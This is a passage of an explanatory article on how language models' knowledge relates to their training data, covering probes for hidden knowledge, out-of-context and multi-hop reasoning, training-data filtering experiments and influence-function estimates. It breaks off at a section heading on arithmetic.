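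One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Proposed answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
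| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When answering the question directly, the model usually generated BMW. When prompted to judge the answers, it rated Volvo Buses and BMW Group equally. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above the others.

The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four question types. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer always worked better than using the probability of producing it, so these models could recognize some answers that they were unlikely to give.

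For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about a sixth of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer first. The 9% falls to 7.2% if we count only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. More sampling would hardly help with such questions. Choosing the sample the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21% to 24%, but accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

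### What the probe may be detecting

A probe is a trained model, so its success may partly reflect what the probe learned in its own training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes this long-standing criticism and adds that a probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use for its task.

The probe in *Inside-Out* could have learned what right answers tend to look like, though it can't simply have memorized who is married to whom. Gekhman and colleagues tested it on new questions and removed people who would have appeared in both the training and test couples with the roles swapped. But the probe trained on 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, while the external scores had no such training. Every right answer in the training set exactly matched a database entry, whereas the wrong ones were sampled freely from the model. The probe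 might therefore favour "Volvo Buses" because it learned to prefer the database's way of writing names.

Comparing a probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would show how much the probe adds. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports such a comparison for probes that judge a model's generated answers, and a classifier using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes. The paper also describes a task in which the text of an answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge a proposed final position. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.50. Probes can therefore find information that a model's output doesn't show, although this task requires calculation rather than recall of a stored fact.

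Another objection is that a probe may track how familiar a connection is instead of whether it is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name often appears near Chicago, and the same association leads the model to say, correctly, that he studied there. The internal processes behind the two statements may be nearly the same.

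To test this, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the network and measured how much the output changed. They counted a wrong answer as association-driven if the block changed the output more than it did on average for right answers. On Llama 3 8B, methods for detecting errors scored 0.86–0.93 on the other wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.48–0.69 on the association-driven ones. Association-driven errors were rare for obscure subjects but made up about 29% of errors for the most popular ones.

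*Inside-Out* partly answers this objection, because its wrong candidates came from the model itself and many of them, like BMW, were probably associated with the subject. But a perfect ranking might still show only that the model associates the right answer most closely with the subject, much as a model may connect Dante with Florence without holding the fact that he was born there.

### Testing with questions alone

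Calderon and colleagues avoid these problems by using only models' answers. They tested 13 models, from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of their 2,150 facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In the encoding test, the models received the start of the band's Wikipedia article and had to continue it with Paterson's name. In the recall test, without the article, they had to say which bassist formed the band and which band Paterson formed.

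A fact counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four questions, but it counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks. Calderon and colleagues chose these rules because reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks, while one success is enough to show that a fact is stored.

| Model | Not encoded or recalled | Encoded but never recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled without reasoning |
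|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The smallest model fails mostly on facts it never encoded. Gemini 3 Pro has encoded nearly seven in eight of the facts that it can't recall even with reasoning. Larger Gemma models encode far more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts that they encode and never recall is also larger.

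The strict rule for recall accounts for part of the gap. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered both wordings of the direct question, the one about the bassist, for 83% of the facts it had encoded. It correctly answered both wordings of the reversed question for 74%, and all four questions for only about 65%. If only the direct questions count, it failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts instead of 35%. The model can therefore state many of the "lost" facts in one direction.

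The article might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess. For the strongest models, nearly all facts still counted as encoded when a model had to answer correctly every time, but a consistent guess could pass that test too. However, Gemini 3 Pro could answer all four questions about 87% of the facts without the article if allowed to reason. Guessing from the article could therefore mainly explain the 11% of facts that it seemed to encode but never recalled. The smallest model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the article didn't help it guess many of them.

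The clearest behavioural evidence of hidden knowledge is a model recalling a fact only when it reasons, because it eventually answers from its own parameters. The model might instead be working out the answer from other facts. But in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with under 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find a fact it already holds.

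The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the comparison also includes only about 40 facts that the model had not encoded. But the facts are simple, such as who joined a band, and most would be hard to deduce from anything else.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made the models trained to do it more consistent in giving the right answer, so it did not help them just by making their answers more varied and giving them more chances to be right. With reasoning, the larger Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, were more likely to get an answer right at least once but less likely to get it right every time.

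### Rare facts and reversed questions

These results limit what we can conclude from the earlier evidence on long-tail facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that models rarely answer questions correctly about facts with few relevant documents, but they measured recall, which can't show whether the models had encoded the facts.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

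Multiplying the encoding rate by the recall rate shows that the model encoded and recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, but its recall rate for them had stayed the same, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. So nearly all of this model's difficulty with rare Wikipedia facts comes from recall. Reasoning added 20 points to recall of the rare facts and 11 to recall of the popular ones.

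Even so, the models of 2023 may not have held most of the long-tail facts they failed to state. In the three smallest Gemma models, the gap between rare and popular facts was not much larger in recall than in encoding. BLOOM and its contemporaries were also much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, so many rare facts may have been missing from their parameters. But a wrong answer from any model is not enough to show that the model lacks the fact. This also matters for privacy, because a model that gets someone's personal details wrong may still hold them and give them in response to a different prompt.

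Calderon and colleagues also reinterpret the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't infer "B is A". Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. But when they chose from four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the connection in both directions and fail only to recall it.

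The multiple-choice result shows that a model can hold a fact and fail a reversed question about it, but it leaves open whether the model has stored a second, reversed connection. Asked which band Paterson formed, a model given "Love and Money" as an option can recall the band's members and match Paterson to one of them, using the fact in the direction it was learned. A model with no connection from Paterson to the band could therefore choose correctly, and Berglund and colleagues' models seemed to lack that kind of connection.

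The same explanation could apply to reasoning, which cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. A model that reasons can list several bands and check the members of each.

Changing a question's wording mattered much less than changing its direction. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests.

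### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why reasoning helps models answer questions that don't need several steps, such as which year someone won an award. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which users can turn reasoning on or off without changing the parameters. They asked each model 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, and allowed up to 100 attempts.

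All three models answered more questions correctly with reasoning on. When Qwen3-32B had many attempts at each SimpleQA-Verified question, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. The benefit of reasoning was no larger for questions that require several steps, although there were too few of those for a precise comparison.

Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt was still higher than with reasoning off, at 26% instead of 21% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55% instead of 46% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. But filler of any length did worse than real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified more than about 2,000 tokens of it was counterproductive.

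The content of the reasoning also helps, because a model often recalls related facts before it answers. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and then correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and added the list to the question, without the statement that gave the answer. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless filler of the same length, the model named the seventh king.

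On both sets of questions, lists of recalled facts helped more than filler of equal length. The lists probably work much like the article in Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding, by surrounding the question with text similar to the model's training data, although here the model generated that text itself.

Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71% of cases when every recalled fact was true and 32% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still right less often, but the difference was considerably smaller.

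### Facts outside Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good place to look for facts that a model holds but fails to state. Developers usually include it in their training data, and other websites copy and paraphrase its articles, so a model may have seen the facts on even a little-read page many times. Calderon and colleagues used only the opening summaries of articles, which tend to contain the most important facts, and they warn that their findings may not extend to other sources.

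Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, searched OLMo 2's training corpus for people and things whose names appear exactly once, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. A probe scored 84% at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own answers scored 54%. These percentages measure different tasks, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the models hold but fail to state. An exact search for a name also misses other spellings, and a model may be able to answer a question about an unfamiliar thing from general knowledge.

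To check what the probe was detecting, Ye and colleagues also tested it on questions about events after the models' training data ended. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored only 51–64%. The drop suggests that its success on older material depended on something the models had learned in training, though this could be familiarity with the names involved. Ye and colleagues may have exaggerated the drop by removing every new question that any of the models could answer in open-ended form.

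Models seem to fail to encode many facts that few people write about. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for the codes that medical databases assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. It gave the right code for only 22 of 800 terms. Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, which may explain part of this result. Nobody outside Meta can check how often the codes appeared in its training data.

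The researchers then looked for hidden knowledge of codes from a second database, which covers genes. They sampled 50 answers for each of about 380 terms whose codes the model had got wrong. The right code appeared at least once for 40 of the terms. That is too many to be luck, since 50 random guesses from the database's more than 39,000 codes would include the right one for only about one term in 800. The right code never appeared for the other terms, but some of those codes may still have been in the parameters, since even 1,000 samples can miss an answer that a probe ranks first.

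Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi next fine-tuned the model on the codes of 400 other gene terms. It then gave the right code for 22 of the terms it had previously got wrong, even though none of their codes were in the new training data. Most of the 22 were among the 40 terms whose codes had turned up in the samples. The model probably already held those codes, and practice with other terms made it better at producing them. It barely improved on the terms for which it had shown no trace of the right code.

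## Can a model know something that no document in its training data says?

A model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states, as long as the documents together imply it. In one experiment, models trained only on an unnamed city's distances and directions from other cities could often identify the city. Such inference is unreliable, and it can't supply a fact that nothing in the corpus implies, such as a stranger's birthday. Models can also reproduce passages that researchers removed from the corpus, though usually because close copies remained.

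Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training that are not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Suppose a model answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing any intermediate steps. Unless it has seen this question before, it must have connected Swift's birth year, 1989, with that year's winner. Evans notes that a model could do such reasoning while it computes the answer or earlier, during training.

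### A city known only by its distances

In the best-known experiment, from *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on questions about five real cities hidden behind names such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and a known city. One example put City 50337, which was Paris, 16,900 km from Sydney. The other four hidden cities were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

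One distance can't identify a city. The points 16,900 km from Sydney form a circle on the globe, and a second distance, from another city, usually narrows them to the two points where the circles cross. A third distance shows which of the two is correct. The training data therefore determined each location, although no single example did. The models were trained on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances so that a model couldn't match them to ones it had memorized earlier.

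When the researchers then asked which city a name stood for, with no distances in the prompt, the models gave the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned which five cities were hidden, but not which was which, would be right 20% of the time. The models also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The training examples never mentioned food, so the models had to combine the location they had inferred with what they already knew about the country.

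### Coins, functions and hidden values

Treutlein and colleagues tested the same ability with four other tasks.

| Task | Each training example | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a biased coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but better than the baseline |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The formula | Right for many simple functions, worse for those that both multiply and add |
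| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

The coins show how many examples a model can combine. Some coins came up heads 70% of the time and others 80%. An observer needs at least 122 flips to tell the two kinds apart with 90% confidence. In 122 flips, we would expect about 85 heads from the first kind and 98 from the second. The models rarely stated the right bias, but those trained on an 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than those trained on a 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 models correctly.

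In the functions task, the models could work out an input from an output, although they had trained only in the other direction. This seems to conflict with the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded because a function follows a simple rule they already know how to invert, whereas no rule connects a film with the name of its director. The models were weaker at applying one learned function to the result of another. They beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though the researchers had given them practice with other functions.

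GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when it was given up to 200 training examples in its prompt, with no written reasoning, than when it was fine-tuned. It essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. Going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models probably inferred the hidden facts during training, because a model that can't solve the problem with the examples in its prompt is unlikely to solve it by recalling them.

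That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favoured fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had thousands of relevant examples, up to 32,000 for parity, and the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 also did better with examples in the prompt.

Treutlein and colleagues gave four out-of-context reasoning tasks to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On three of them, it was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage there must have come from drawing better conclusions. Both models are now old, and the training data was far tidier than a web corpus, where clues about one fact are scattered among millions of irrelevant pages. But the researchers point out that the variety of a real corpus might help models draw such conclusions.

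Later experiments found that a model can infer facts about itself from its training examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, a model trained on examples of insecure code could report that the code it writes is insecure. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

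### Combining two facts in one step

The hidden cities required a model to combine thousands of examples of the same kind. Combining just two different facts can be harder. In an early test, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One document might say that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot, and another that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the model to reply as Latent AI's assistant, without mentioning Pangolin or German in the prompt. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, behaved like the right chatbot 9% of the time.

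Even in the easier version, in which the prompt named the chatbot, GPT-3 improved only when the training data described each chatbot in varied wording. When the data repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, which Berglund, Stickland and colleagues consider no real improvement on the 2% it scored before training. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. Small models learned to repeat the descriptions perfectly but were much worse at acting on them.

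These low scores date from 2023, but the next generation of models still had this difficulty. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to four models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance on questions that combined two facts when they had to answer immediately. They answered such questions well when they could write out their reasoning.

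Models do better with real facts learned in ordinary training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (radon, because he died at 86). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, got 31% and 7%.

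A model can sometimes answer a two-step question correctly by using a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" simply because many documents mention her together with that country. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt's questions seem less open to this particular shortcut, since few writers have had reason to mention Tesla's death and radon together.

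Greenblatt's results probably differ from the earlier ones for two reasons. His models were newer and presumably much larger, and their training data included the real facts in many wordings and contexts, whereas the invented facts came from a short period of fine-tuning. A November 2026 paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series of controlled experiments suggests that size and the amount of training matter even without fine-tuning. It tested two-step questions about birth years on models trained only on a general corpus. Only the models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

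A model may also have to reason backwards, from an observation to the fact that explains it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without examples of their replies. They then gave GPT-4o a conversation in which its own earlier answers fitted one of the chatbots, and asked GPT-4o for its name. After answering in German, it was more likely to call itself Pangolin, the chatbot described as speaking German. It mostly failed to identify the other two. One of these favours words beginning with a vowel, and GPT-4o became less likely to give its name after seeing such answers. The smaller GPT-4o mini mostly failed with all three names, although both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

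A model that can write out intermediate steps before answering can state a conclusion that no document in its training data contains. For example, it can write down Tesla's age at death, then find the element with that atomic number. It is limited mainly by whether it can recall the separate facts and recognize that they belong together.

### Completing text that researchers removed

A language model can complete a sequence word for word without having trained on an exact copy of it. In Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, a new model still completed about 40% of the sequences whose exact copies they had removed from the corpus. The share was even higher in *Train Once, Answer All*, which removed every exact copy of 1,000 sequences that an OLMo 2 model could complete. A new model of the same size still completed 74.4% of them word for word.

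One text that the original model could complete, a genealogy website's invitation to find more relatives with the surname Karri, shows how this is possible. The site presumably has the same page for thousands of other surnames. Deleting the exact text for Karri leaves those pages in the training data, and the prompt supplies the name, so the model only has to continue a template it has learned well. Huang and colleagues found that such templates also explain why models seem to have memorized many texts from one exposure.

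Other sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals, survive because they are predictable. Liu and colleagues estimated how many by checking whether models trained on different data could complete them too. As they removed overlapping text from the corpus more thoroughly, these other models could complete a larger share of the surviving sequences. They found no case in which a model had composed a removed passage more creatively.

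In their experiments with corrupted texts, models could usually recover an article from versions in which the researchers had randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, even though this changes most of the tokens. The models were much worse at assembling it from overlapping fragments surrounded by random tokens. They mostly failed with fragments of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with fragments of 100. Repairing many damaged copies of a whole text therefore seems easier for a model than joining pieces of it, even when the pieces together contain every word.

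### Removing a whole topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence that removing documents can be useful even if models can infer missing facts and restore missing text. To test whether leaving out documents about hazardous biology would produce a model that lacks that knowledge, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only which documents the corpus contained.

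Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage it restored flagged documents that a classifier had classified as harmless. The researchers then tested the models with questions on related biology that are not dangerous in themselves.

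The researchers took unusual care to keep guessing from raising the model's score. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they never showed the model the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the question as right if the correct answer had the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

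| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the removed topic, they were close to chance when the researchers scored each answer separately, but about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. The models may have learned some relevant facts from documents that the filter missed, inferred some answers from ordinary biology, or used clues that the researchers had not removed from the answer options.

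Another of their experiments supports the last explanation. They trained the filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false information, hoping to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. Test scores often went up instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

A low score could also mean that a model holds the facts but fails to state them. To check this, the researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble a model's internal activity on a topic after it has learned about it. They trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia text about other subjects. The circuit-broken models' scores on the original topic quickly recovered. The unrelated text can't have taught them the facts, so the facts must still have been in their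 parameters. The filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models also resisted further training on the hazardous topic, which ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. If they had held most of the facts in hidden form, this training should have brought those facts back quickly. The training text included the papers the questions were based on, so this is also an example of a model learning less from relevant text than one might expect.

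The filtered models still did well when the prompt contained a summary of a paper with the answer. They could read and reason about biology, and lacked only the particular facts.

Filtering training data seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on a corpus with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents.

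### Absence compared with presence

In the *Deep Ignorance* models, a topic's absence from the training data predicted ignorance better than its presence predicted knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. When O'Brien and colleagues scored answers separately, the unfiltered model got 36.3%, which corresponds to knowing about 15% of the answers, and the strongly filtered model got 24.4%, which corresponds to knowing essentially none. By this estimate, the unfiltered model did not know most of the answers even though its corpus covered the topic.

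The multiple-choice scores differ less clearly, with about 24% of the answers known before filtering and 14% after. Nobody checked whether the unfiltered corpus contained every answer, so these figures may understate how well presence predicts knowledge. But Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing the relevant documents sharply lowered accuracy on well-covered questions, but models often failed even when all the relevant documents were in the corpus.

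The comparison can differ for a stronger model. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded over 98% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so for that kind of fact, presence in the training data is an excellent guide to what the model has encoded, though not necessarily to what it will say. Stronger models are also better at working out what their documents imply, so a fact's absence from the training data is a worse guide to whether they lack it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-step questions, and most of its correct answers were conclusions that probably no document states.

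The kind of fact matters as much as the model. If a birthday appears nowhere in the corpus and nothing else implies it, even the best model can only guess. If the missing fact is the name of a city whose distances from other cities are all in the corpus, a model may well infer it. Technical knowledge lies between these cases, because general principles imply some of it and the rest depends on experimental results.

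Absence is also much harder to establish than presence. One document is enough to show that a fact is in the corpus, but to show that it isn't, researchers have to rule out paraphrases, translations and near-duplicates as well as exact copies. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much to reduce the risk of missing something. Their strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage, while one of their more selective filters, which they used for another model, removed only 0.9%. In *Train Once, Answer All*, a search for exact copies would have found none of the 1,000 removed sequences, but predicting from this that the model didn't know them would have been wrong for nearly three-quarters of them.

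## Do skills depend on the training data in the same way as facts?

Skills also depend on the training data, but usually not on documents that contain the answer. A model that states a fact has usually trained on text that gives it, but a model may apply a procedure to a problem it never trained on after training on many other examples of that procedure. A model can also lose a skill during training even while it continues to train on examples of it.

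We can search a corpus for "Dante was born in Florence" and count the results, but we can't search for the skill of addition in the same way. There are 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another, and a model can learn to add from textbooks, invoices and computer code that use the same method to get different answers. To find out which documents mattered, researchers have to estimate how much each one changed the model.

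### Estimating a document's influence

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made such estimates for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Retraining the models without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so they used influence functions, which estimate from the finished model how leaving out a document would have changed the probability of the model's answer.

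The estimate uses gradients. A text's gradient lists how much its cross-entropy would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter. If the changes that lower the cross-entropy of a document also lower that of the model's answer, training on the document made the answer more probable. The formula is

influence = g<sub>answer</sub> · H<sup>−1</sup>g<sub>document</sub>,

where each g is a gradient and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products. Ignoring H for a moment, suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (2, −1) for the document and (3, 1) for the answer. The influence is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, so the document helped. The term H<sup>−1</sup> corrects for the rest of the corpus. It gives less weight to changes that would quickly raise the average loss on everything else.

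Ranking every document in the corpus for one question would take about as much computation as training the model. Ruis and colleagues therefore used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of the line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

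For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found an answer only twice, each time with its steps in separate documents. For the larger model, they found answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. They attribute the lower percentage to the larger model's factual questions being more obscure.

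For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found a needed step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in the sample but outside the top 500 documents. They found only three such steps for slopes and linear equations, so the absence of answers from the top documents means little for those tasks.

The documents that ranked highly often showed the method. For the slope questions, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. These documents appeared 51 times in the larger model's lists, but only eight of them were different. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers in the questions differed. Most factual questions showed no such overlap, and neither did most questions that only looked like the maths problems. Gu and colleagues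 later used the same slope task to show that models learn a procedure only when examples of it exceed a certain share of the training data.

### How far to trust the estimates

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely for such simple maths. Their estimates also covered only part of each network and left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

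A controlled test from November 2026 raises a further doubt. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a grammar rule or connected the two names in a fact. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences.

The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained an example varied widely. It was up to 86% for the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", at most 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn about "himself". For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both.

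So if none of the documents listed as influential contains the answer, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use documents that do. The difference between factual and reasoning questions is harder to dismiss, because the same method produced both results. But the method may work better for some kinds of learning than for others.

Retraining gives more direct evidence. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the larger models fell to about chance or below on three of the four grammar rules when trained without direct examples. Accuracy on facts fell only from 20.5% in the first Wikipedia model to 17.3% in the second. The second model missed 261 facts that the first had got right, about 40% of the first model's correct answers, but it must have gained about 160 others. One reason for the gains is that the test was multiple choice, so deleting sentences about Warsaw could stop a model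 from choosing Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

Models can learn some grammatical rules even when researchers remove every direct example from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models still learned to accept phrases like "a beautiful five days", apparently from related constructions.

A small amount of the right text can also teach a skill that applies beyond that text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers replaced 0.09% of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with synthetic school maths problems. The model could then solve harder problems than any of the synthetic ones, which contained none of the test solutions. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models first on abstract data, which contains procedures but no facts about the world, improved their later learning from language, code and mathematics.

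### Whether answers follow the frequencies in the corpus

If a model answers by recalling text, it should give higher probabilities to answers that often appear alongside the words of the question. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They matched phrases in each question with phrases of similar meaning in the correct answer, then searched the models' training corpus for both. For example, if "capital of Poland" appeared 1,000 times and 300 documents contained both it and "Warsaw", the pair would score 0.3. They then ranked the pairs by this score and by the model's probability, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

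For the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. A correlation of 0.35 is still modest, explaining only about 12% of the variation in rank. There was no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Larger models also produced more translations with phrase pairs that appeared in no document.

The larger models translated better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the training data. However, the frequency of a particular phrase pair didn't predict the probability a model assigned to it.

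The maths result is much weaker evidence. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and we can't learn what a skill depends on from models that lack it. Counting pairs of phrases may also be a poor way to find text that teaches a calculation.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

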